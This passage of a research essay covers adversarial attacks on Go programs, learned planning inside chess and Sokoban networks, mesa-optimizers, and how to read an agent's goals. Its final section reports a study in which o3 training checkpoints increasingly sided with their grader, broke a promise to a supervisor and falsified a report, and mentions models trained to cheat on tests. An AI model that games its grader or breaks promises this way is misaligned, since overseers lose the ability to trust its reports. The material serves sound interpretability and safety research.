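The way a convolutional network passes information between neighbours therefore can't be the only cause. The transformer may still count around loops, since it could also have learned a shortcut that works in nearly every game. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested the cyclic attack on a network that combines the two designs. According to Tseng and colleagues, this network was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

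They think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that only plays copies of itself never faces an opponent that makes loops on purpose, and when a loop does appear, both sides misjudge it in the same way. An experimenter could test this by training the same network design against a varied population of opponents, including some that look for weaknesses.

### A gift of two stones

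One of the adversaries trained against the December 2023 network exploited a different weakness with what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two, in a shape where KataGo would normally recapture one. The adversary arranges the board so that recapturing would recreate an earlier position. The superko rule forbids this, so a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life.

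The attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but its success dropped sharply above 1,024 visits. Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions did not change with the superko rule, although the network receives the rule as input. The shape is fairly common and usually harmless, and the rule almost never affects the right move. Wu's best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless everywhere.

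The line KataGo misses here is only two or three moves long. The search code applies the superko rule correctly, so a search that follows the line far enough finds that KataGo can't recapture. An attacker can't make the line longer, whereas in the cyclic attack the decisive move can come many moves before the capture.

Pelrine easily reproduced the gift by hand when KataGo used a single visit, but could not reproduce it at 256 or 512 visits. The attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but does not search it long enough to find the reply. After Wu added examples to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

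Changing the superko setting affects only what follows from a move, and leaves the stones, the search and the value of a win the same. If KataGo's network forecast these positions correctly, its estimate would change with the setting. The estimate does not change, so the error is in the network's forecast of what the move leads to.

### KataGo's networks in 2026

KataGo has grown much stronger since these experiments. Volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games, and the highest-rated network on KataGo's own training page is a large network added in April 2026. Around August, KataGo also released transformer-based networks, which the analysis service AI Sensei adopted for its users. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, these networks misread complicated fights less often.

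Neither page reports a test against cyclic attacks. The ratings don't show how well the networks resist these attacks, because they come from games among KataGo's own networks, which aren't built to trap each other in loops. In a note on a small network from 2025, KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that shallow networks may be especially weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races, and that Go networks in general already have trouble there. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that the new design has fixed the problem.

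### Wrong belief or wrong aim

The evidence suggests that KataGo had a wrong belief about the looped group rather than a wrong aim. A program with a wrong aim could correctly forecast a loss and keep playing the same way, but KataGo forecast a win. Its forecast fell once its search reached the capture, and in most of the ten test positions more search led it to a winning move.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent, which suggests that it did not leave the loop undefended as a calculated risk to gain points elsewhere. Its reward for points could have led it to take such a risk, but the estimate should then have reflected that risk.

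The reward for points may still affect how often KataGo loses to these attacks. An early version of its network lost less often to one form of the attack than later versions did. After reviewing the games, Wang and colleagues suspected that the early version judged the positions no better but made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, some of which happened to save the group. Removing the reward for points might likewise lead KataGo to defend more and lose less often, without making its estimates more accurate.

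More search could mislead an experimenter in the same way if it only made KataGo less likely to form loops. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who rarely eats poisonous mushrooms because they dislike all mushrooms, even if they are bad at telling which ones are poisonous. The ten fixed positions are better evidence than the win rates because the loop was already on the board in all ten, and KataGo only had to evaluate it.

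A fault in the training of the gift adversary illustrates a failure of the terminal score. Tseng and colleagues limited the length of games and scored the board as it stood when a game reached the limit. The adversary learned to prolong many of its games to the limit with repeated captures. The researchers worried that it could win this way from positions it would have lost if play had continued. When they counted every game that reached the limit as a loss for the adversary, the share of such games fell from 59 to 22 per cent, and a heavier penalty reduced it to zero.

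KataGo got better at handling loops of stones because Wu added examples of positions it had misjudged to its training data. This changed how KataGo scored those positions, and therefore how it played, while the value of a win stayed the same.

"Belief" may be too strong a word. KataGo's training games contained hardly any large loops, so training did not determine how the network should handle them. Its output in these positions may be a by-product of calculations that work for other shapes, and it would be equally fair to say that KataGo has no aim there.

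The lack of examples explains why the value network's forecast is bad, but the forecast is still wrong, because the estimated chance of winning doesn't match the result under the rules. KataGo also has the relevant preference. Its estimate correctly falls once the loop is captured, even though more than 100 moves may remain and the search is nowhere near a finished game. The network therefore rates the position after the capture as bad for KataGo. It doesn't connect that position to the one a few moves earlier, but a deeper search can supply the connection.

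The objection is stronger against KataGo without search, which lost all 1,048 games. Its value network still makes a false forecast, but this version doesn't use the forecast to choose its moves. It is safer to say that the program repeats the kinds of moves that usually win than to say it has an aim and a mistaken belief about how to achieve it.

### Predicting the result

Knowing what a strong player is trying to achieve should make the result easier to predict than the moves. KataGo's losses are a serious exception, because its terminal score was correct, its search was working and its record was excellent. It lost 1,007 of the 1,052 games at 4,096 visits, whereas an observer who gave it a 99.9 per cent chance of winning each game against a novice would have expected about one loss.

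Ratings would have misled the observer just as badly. The Elo system predicts a player's share of wins from the difference in rating, D:

share won by the weaker player = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Tseng and colleagues estimate the original KataGo network's Elo rating at about 5,120 with 4,096 visits. The highest human rating on record was 3,877 on the same scale, so the Elo formula predicts that the best human ever rated would win about one game in 1,300 against it. The formula assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. That assumption fails here, because the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to ordinary amateurs.

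The adversary could win only because it had some ability to predict KataGo's moves. It used its predictions to find positions that KataGo misjudged, and won nearly all its games while playing badly by any other standard. Copying the moves it predicted would have won about half the games at best.

The adversary's losses show that it depended on predicting KataGo's moves correctly. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in four of them it could have captured the loop but let KataGo escape. Some of these mistakes happened because the adversary predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo did no search and would not defend. In a separate set of five positions where the adversary had thrown away a win, it found the right move once it simulated enough of KataGo's search. This took 100,000 simulated visits in one position and as few as 10 in others.

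KataGo can also fail without an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black wins by following a simple rule. If White threatens to separate two of Black's groups, Black connects them; otherwise, Black connects any two others. KataGo played both sides and lost 40 per cent of the games as Black. An observer could not have worked out that figure just from knowing that both players were trying to win.

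An observer who knows KataGo's aim can tell what outcome its moves will favor when its estimates are right. To predict the result, the observer also needs to know how accurate those estimates are in the positions that will arise, which an opponent may be choosing. Pelrine knew this after studying the adversary's games, and could expect to beat KataGo even after giving it nine stones.

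## Search learned inside a neural network

KataGo's search is ordinary code, so an inspector could compare the search's results with the network's forecasts. Other networks choose a move in a single pass, without search code. They may still look ahead, because training can produce this kind of calculation if it helps a network choose good moves. To read such a network's objective, an inspector would first have to find the parts of a planner among its activations, the numbers it computes from a position to choose a move.

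### What counts as a learned optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on how the system works rather than what it achieves. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to keep water in the bottle. Deep Blue is an optimizer, but a program that looked up the same moves in an enormous list would not be.

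Training is also a search, through possible weights for a network. If it produces a network that itself searches, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for below) and its objective the mesa-objective. No programmer writes the mesa-objective, which only has to produce good scores in training and may differ from the training objective in other situations. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door and a red object that wasn't a door.

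The mesa-objective also differs from what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioral objective, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's actions. For a bottle cap, that might be a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the bottle cap does. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner has the same kind of reward, which only restates the behavior.

To show that a network fits the definition, an experimenter would have to find candidate moves or plans, predictions of where they lead, values for those outcomes, and a comparison of those values that determines the move. Candidates and predictions alone would show that the network looks ahead, but not what its objective is. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

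### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Leela Chess Zero normally plays with Monte Carlo tree search, but its policy network can also play alone, with a rating above 2600 on Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the policy network itself looks ahead. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could examine what it stored at each one.

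The researchers needed positions where simple rules of thumb would fail. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network that judged only the current position would be unlikely to treat h4 as special.

Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy in which the winning move no longer worked, perhaps because one piece had been removed. They then reran the original puzzle, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the winning move became less likely, the original activations had carried information the network needed. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the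 weaker network's, so that the method would pick out whatever Leela did better.

They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives the winning move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third ply ends (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the destinations of the first and third plies left 61 squares, and patching the most damaging of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

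A transformer passes information between squares through attention heads, which each assign a weight to every pair of squares. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information back from the destination of the third ply to the destination of the first. Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads carried information between squares linked by a knight, bishop or rook move. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third ply's destination, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. The network apparently uses these heads to compute what a piece could do after reaching a square.

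Finally, they trained a probe, a small separate model that reads a fact from a network's activations. It identified the destination of the third ply with 92 per cent accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached only 15 per cent, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

These experiments found a candidate line and some of its consequences. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines, and they found no values attached to the line. The evidence is also weaker for the opponent's reply, which minimax requires, because patching the reply's destination had much less effect. The researchers suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles.

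In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found similar signs of the fifth ply and weak signs of the seventh. The same attention head carried information back from these later plies when the moves followed a similar pattern of squares, so the network seems to reuse a general mechanism at different depths.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Patching the third ply of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. This is good evidence that the network represents both lines, but weaker evidence that it compares their values. The probabilities must add up to one, so anything that makes one of the two leading moves less likely will make the other more likely. Cruz concludes that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

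### Winning moves lost in the last layers

Even a network that looks ahead may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the logit lens to Leela, passing the activations from a middle layer straight to the output stage to show what the network would play if it stopped there. Some researchers think such networks work by iterative inference, with each layer improving on the previous layer's output. Leela only partly fits that description. Its play improves from layer to layer, reaching a rating of about 2270, but its ranking of moves in the middle layers has almost nothing in common with its final ranking.

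In many puzzles, a middle layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using the same kind of filtering as for their 23,601 solved ones. They repeated the patching, attention and probe experiments and found that the network still looked ahead. A probe identified the third ply with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in the solved puzzles. About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles called for a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of them the network played a quiet move instead.

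Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a habit of safe play. They used hand-written evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish and found that the late layers increasingly favored moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats. When they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to those threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shifted network solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved, and shifts in random directions helped much less.

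The network's own value output is evidence against the reading that its objective is partly to stay safe. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose. The training objective did not favour safe moves there either. Leela's policy network is trained to copy how its search distributes visits, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the winning move received 93 per cent of the visits on average. Such positions were probably absent from the network's training, and it applied a pattern that works in ordinary ones. As with KataGo without search, the policy did not use the network's own forecasts.

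An inspector who found the look-ahead and assumed it chose the move would have been wrong about all 8,648 positions. Someone who read only Worstfish's search would make the same mistake.

Language models can write out their search as text, which makes it easier to see, but the text may not determine the move. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs search trees from the written reasoning of models playing four-in-a-row. The models searched less deeply than people do. Search depth explained no further differences in performance once the number of alternatives a model considered was accounted for.

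### Ladders in Go

A ladder is a chase that zigzags across the board in Go. One player threatens to capture a group on every move, and the other extends it by one stone each time to escape. A single stone far away can decide whether the group survives. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum thread on the Go program Leela Zero, xela estimates that reading a ladder can take about 60 moves and asks whether the policy network can see the result "at a glance". Ladders are a good place to look for learned search because they are long but almost every move is forced.

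Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, identified a very small set of components in Leela Zero's network that cause its judgement of ladders. Du also used a technique similar to the logit lens to find channels that keep an interpretable meaning throughout the network. For instance, the network stores information about the value of the board in checkerboard patterns.

The ladder components predict where a line leads. That alone does not show that the network plays the ladder out internally, because a few components could detect a stone in the ladder's path without representing the moves in between. The checkerboard patterns contain a forecast of the result, and the channels that respond to loops in KataGo similarly seem to affect one. Neither finding locates a separate objective that the network uses to score the forecast.

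### Plans in a Sokoban network

Researchers have made the most progress with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each stands on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They studied a recurrent network called DRC, which carries activations over from one step to the next. They used model-free training, giving the network neither a search procedure nor a model of how the game responds to moves.

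Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better when given the network's activations than when given the board. Their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the grid. The routes grew from both ends at once, and in some levels the network first formed a blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one.

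To test whether these routes guide the agent, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe has a list of weights, w, for each answer it can give, and adding that list to the activations g at a square makes the network represent that answer there:

g′ = g + w

They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the answer "never" on the short route and the direction that led along the long route at its start. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with edits taken from untrained probes as a control.

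| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Control | Box goes the long way | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent still pushed every box onto a target, so the edits changed its plan and left its goal alone.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues worked with harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing the predicted direction of a box changed its movement accordingly in 49 per cent of cases. The edits seemed to work only when they did not push the box into an obvious dead end. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. Taufeeque and colleagues explain this by noting that they had edited a single square,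 and the activations at other squares still described the old plan. The result therefore need not show that the agent has a goal that survives changes to its plan.

### Walking in circles

The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. It loses 0.1 points for every step, so the walk looks wasteful. An observer who assumed the agent planned well might conclude that it was rewarded for walking.

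Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent was gaining time to compute. They already knew that it solved more levels if they made it wait at the start, and that its plan became longer and more accurate during the wait. They recorded 13,702 circles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps, before the agent could do any damage.

The researchers compared the agent's plan during circles with its plan at the same point in other games, using F1, an accuracy score that penalises both missed and false predictions. The plan scored 51 per cent at the start of a circle and 68 per cent elsewhere. It then improved by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps at the start of a level, about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced individual circles with waits of the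 same length, and in at least 60 per cent of levels the agent then followed the same path for 30 steps or more.

The original agent could not stand still, so the researchers trained new versions that could, with a smaller penalty than for moving. As the penalty for standing still shrank, these agents did more of it, while the total number of steps they spent standing or circling stayed about the same. The agents were evidently using these steps to gain time and chose whichever kind had the smallest penalty.

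The rewards explain why training would preserve the habit. Finishing a level earns 10 points, and walking a four-step circle loses 0.4. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, the circle increases the expected total reward when it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points.

Giving the agent free time is similar to the depth test for chess engines. But the agent also walks in circles when it has made a level unsolvable, and continues until time runs out. Free time at the start would remove those circles only if it kept the agent from making the level unsolvable.

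### Values without a written objective

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found plans in the network but no sign that it compared them by value, and they reported with low confidence that it did not search in that sense. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of the planning process through the network's weights, and they now argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

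The network stores its plan in channels, each of which mostly stands for one direction of movement. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold such paths. Erasing the values those channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also erased 37 of the 59 path channels, chosen at random, which still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

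Small sets of weights called kernels extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels encode where a push would move a box, which is part of a model of the game. Walls produce negative numbers that travel back along a path and erase it, so another can replace it. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues made the numbers at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall.

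When two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other and only the stronger one stays active. The researchers built a level with two equally good paths and removed the connections that cause this suppression, and both paths stayed active. The network therefore has candidate paths, predictions of their consequences and a way to compare them.

The remaining part is the values, and Taufeeque and colleagues propose that the strength of a path serves as one. Targets strengthen the paths that lead to them and obstacles weaken the paths that run into them, much as good and bad outcomes change a move's value in a search. But these strengths don't include a penalty for each step. Routes grow from both ends, and the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes only because the shorter one's ends meet sooner. If each end grows by one square per round of calculation,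 a six-square route is complete after three rounds and suppresses a ten-square route, which would need five. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

This is a small mismatch between the search's objective and the training reward. If the network completed both routes before comparing them, its path strengths would not favor the short one, although the training reward does. Leela drifted in won endgames because its score had a similar gap. In Sokoban, the way the search runs usually hides the mismatch.

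Whether an objective is "explicitly represented" inside the network depends on how strictly one defines the phrase. Taufeeque and colleagues found channels that mark the targets and kernels that start paths there, but nothing that scores a finished level as Deep Blue's code scores checkmate. The same numbers represent both a plan and its value. Each target appears in the network's input only as a red pixel, so on its ordinary levels, searching for targets is equivalent to searching for red pixels.

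An experiment showed that one of the network's failures came from its search. The network cannot solve a simple zigzag level on a 16 by 16 grid, however long it runs, because it trained on small grids and its internal representation of long paths fades. Making the path-extending kernels 1.2 times as strong, without changing anything about the targets, let it solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25.

### Retargeting the search

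If researchers could find the objective inside a network, they might be able to replace it. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the network contains a general search process that can work towards different goals, and that the network's internal concepts correspond to ones people use. Researchers would find the search process and the concept that matches what they want, then make that concept the search's target. If this worked, the mesa-objective would be whatever they had chosen. They would still have to choose well, and Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence.

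In Sokoban, retargeting might mean making paths grow backwards from a square that isn't a target. If the agent then pushed a box there, the edit could still have only forced a plan on it, like the long routes in the experiment by Bush and colleagues. Blocking the route afterwards would be a better test. An agent with a new goal should find another way to the chosen square, while one with a forced plan should get stuck or go back to the real targets. The Sokoban edits described above changed directions and routes, and Leela's steering changed a habit of play, so neither gave the network a new goal. Mazes are a simpler setting for trying retargeting, and in 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues published a study of controlling a maze-solving network.

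Readers of Wentworth's post doubted that trained networks would contain a search that general. One pointed out that a network can consider only a tiny share of possible plans, so most of its work may be choosing which ones to consider, and changing the goal would not change how it chooses. Another gave the example of trying to make Stockfish have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Its search could in principle pursue that goal, but someone would have to replace its evaluation, its rules for discarding moves and its endgame tables, which are all designed for winning.

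One reply in the discussion was that some shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. For example, straight-line distance in a maze is a useful guide whichever point one wants to reach. The Sokoban kernels look like shortcuts of this kind, since they encode how boxes move and where walls are, which would be just as useful for reaching a different square.

KataGo's weight on points in Go and Leela's value for a draw in chess are easy to change, but neither engine could pursue pawns in this way without a forecast of pawns. In the forgotten puzzles, retargeting Leela's look-ahead might not change the move, because the network's last layers override what the look-ahead finds.

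## Language-model agents and the dispute over reading goals from inside

Anyone who looks for an objective inside a network assumes that the goal people attribute to a program corresponds to some part of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned that assumption in the 1970s. In "A Cure for the Common Code?", reprinted in his *Brainstorms* (1978), he recalls a chess programmer saying of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations had that content or anything like it.

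### A goal that no part states

Dennett was answering another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, who held that believing or wanting something means having a sentence in one's head, written in an inner code, that plays the right part in one's thinking. On that view, a theory that predicts people's actions from their beliefs and desires works because it describes processes inside them.

Dennett's first premise is that people believe far more than they could have written down in such a code. For example, his readers had believed for years that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though the thought had probably never occurred to them. He then imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes copy those of a woman called Mary, while Sally's program is equivalent to Ruth's but computes its results differently. Mary's beliefs and desires predict both robots' actions equally well, so Dennett credits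 both robots with them. They may not predict Sally's delays and slips, but he thinks talk of beliefs was never meant to predict those.

A calculation can also predict a creature's choices without taking place inside the creature. If hamsters turned out to decide as Bayes' rule recommends, Dennett sees no reason why their brains would have to contain formulas of probability theory. The chess program supports the same point, and its workings can be inspected. Attributing a belief to the program predicts its play, even though the program contains no sentence stating that belief. Dennett expects the link between people's beliefs and their brain processes to be no more direct.

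He doesn't say why the program brought out its queen, but Shannon's formula could produce such a habit. After both sides have advanced the king's pawn two squares, White's queen has four legal moves and would have 13 from h5. The formula gives a tenth of a point per move, so moving the queen to h5 adds nearly a pawn to White's score, and a shallow search would miss the time White later loses when Black attacks the queen. Although the formula contains no rule about when to move the queen, an inspector could still find the cause by setting the weight on mobility to zero and checking whether the queen stays at home.

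The programmer said that the program thinks it should bring out its queen, which treats the habit as a mistaken belief about good play. If he had said that the program wants its queen out, he would have been describing the same moves as an aim.

### The terminal score as a counterexample

A chess engine's terminal score looks like the kind of part Fodor had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that the "belief-box" and "desire-box" philosophers speak of are metaphors for computational roles. An inner sentence counts as a desire because of the operations that use it. An engine's search uses the rules for moving the pieces to work out where moves lead, then uses the score for checkmate to rank the results, so by that test the rules belong with the engine's beliefs and the score with its desires.

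Dennett's example shows that an accurate description of a program's goals may match no part of the program, but it doesn't show that this is always so. He also allows that explicit inner representations may turn out to be necessary for thought. He objects to making them the test of whether a system has beliefs, because he thinks what matters is how the system's states function.

Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, raises a harder question for Fodor by asking whether someone is on his side if they accept inner states that have meanings and cause actions but are not much like ordinary beliefs and desires. A terminal score is such a state. It causes choices and concerns winning, but it is a single constant, whereas a human player's wish to win is mixed up with many other wishes. Dennett advises trying the boldest theory first and retreating if necessary. Geneticists, for example,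 learned a great deal by treating genes as distinct pieces of DNA, even though the match later proved imperfect.

The two kinds of description support different predictions. The remark about the queen helps an opponent predict play in the opening, while the terminal score helps a programmer predict the effect of an edit. A list of moves that reproduced Deep Blue's play exactly would share Deep Blue's goals by the standard Dennett applies to Sally. But a programmer could make Deep Blue play to lose by reversing its score for checkmate, and could not do the same to the list because it contains no such score.

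Language-model agents are harder to classify. An agent receives its task as text, and its weights come from training on documents and then on tasks that a program or another model grades. It has no code that scores outcomes while it works. Researchers who want to know what it is pursuing have to decode or change its beliefs instead.

### Judging moves by a decoded map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, took the first approach. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI with downloadable weights, navigate grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text, with letters marking its position and the goal, and chose one step at a time. Its choices got worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of its steps lay on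 a shortest path, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

Those figures don't explain why the agent went wrong. Suppose the goal is directly above the agent, and the agent steps left. The step makes sense if the agent believes the goal is up and to the left. If it knows where the goal is, the step needs another explanation, such as poor planning or a different aim.

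To tell these cases apart, the researchers trained a probe on the model's activations just before it began to reason. Given these activations and a square's coordinates, the probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Repeating this for every square produced a map. A probe with one hidden layer labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly, whereas a linear probe labelled only 39 per cent correctly on 11 by 11 grids. The maps were blurred, usually placing the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions but showing walls poorly.

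The researchers then computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. In the table, a density of 1 means a maze with no alternative routes.

| Density of walls | Moves that were best on the true grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
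| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the agent's mistakes would have been correct moves if its decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs account for a substantial share of its failures. The same reasoning led to the conclusion that KataGo's aim was not at fault, because its estimate of winning stayed above 99 per cent.

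The average needs a baseline, though. When the goal is diagonally across open ground, two of the four directions lead towards it, so even an unrelated map would make a mistake look correct up to half the time. In a maze with a single route, the figure would be about a quarter. The results for sparse grids are far above that level, but the result for mazes is not. Scoring the same moves against maps with random errors of the same size would give a fairer comparison.

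Other evidence suggests that the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid. Depending on grid size, 61 to 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid. An agent acting on the decoded map would not get so many of these moves right by chance. The researchers attribute part of the mismatch to reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the true grid did, but extra positions also give any move more chances to count as correct.

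It is also unclear whether the decoded information drives the choice. The researchers copied in activations from a run where the agent or the goal was in a different position. Copying a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers at once always did. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, edits to one layer often changed the agent's route.

Accuracy also depends on when the probe is applied. After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while a separate probe's accuracy in reading the agent's next move from its plan rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. An inspector would do better to look for beliefs before the reasoning and for the chosen move after it.

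Another experiment leaves it unclear whether the agent had a wrong aim or a false belief. The researchers put a key in some grids that had no door to open. The agent still collected it in 17 per cent of its walks, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards it. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, which would make the detour a small wrong aim. But the instructions still explained that keys open doors, so the agent may have believed that it needed one. A probe trained to find doors could help distinguish these explanations. If the agent's map contained a door that wasn't there, the detour would be a mistake about the grid.

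The map does not contain the objective. The probe's "goal" label marks the square where the model places the letter G, and a model told to avoid that square would presumably represent it too. The researchers took the objective from the instructions and used the map to explain why the model departed from it. Giving the opposite instruction would test that assumption, because the map should stay the same while the moves change.

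### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An agent's instructions don't establish its aim if training has taught the model to pursue something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied one such possibility, that a model tries to satisfy the grader that scores it rather than the developers the grader stands in for. Such a model behaves differently from one that tries to satisfy the developers only if it believes that the grader rewards something other than what they want.

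The researchers instilled such beliefs by training models on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and transcripts. One set might describe a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and company leaders who insist on double ones. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so that the trained model could not simply imitate what it read. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

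They had first tried changing a model's belief about one party at a time, but this failed because the change could spread to its beliefs about other parties. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain style of code. The model's aim did not change, but it adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law. Similarly, a model that serves its users might copy the grader's taste because it assumes that users share it.

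The final design therefore sets two parties against each other and trains two copies of the model. In one copy the grader prefers a feature and the other party opposes it, and in the second copy they swap sides. If the copies show the feature at rates R₁ and R₂, the measure is the difference in log odds:

Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

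They then tested four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and European law, while its choices between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

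Another test concerned honesty. To continue a programming job, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Δ |
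|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Whether the late model kept its word depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. In one of these models, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86. In another, it rose only from 2 to 15.

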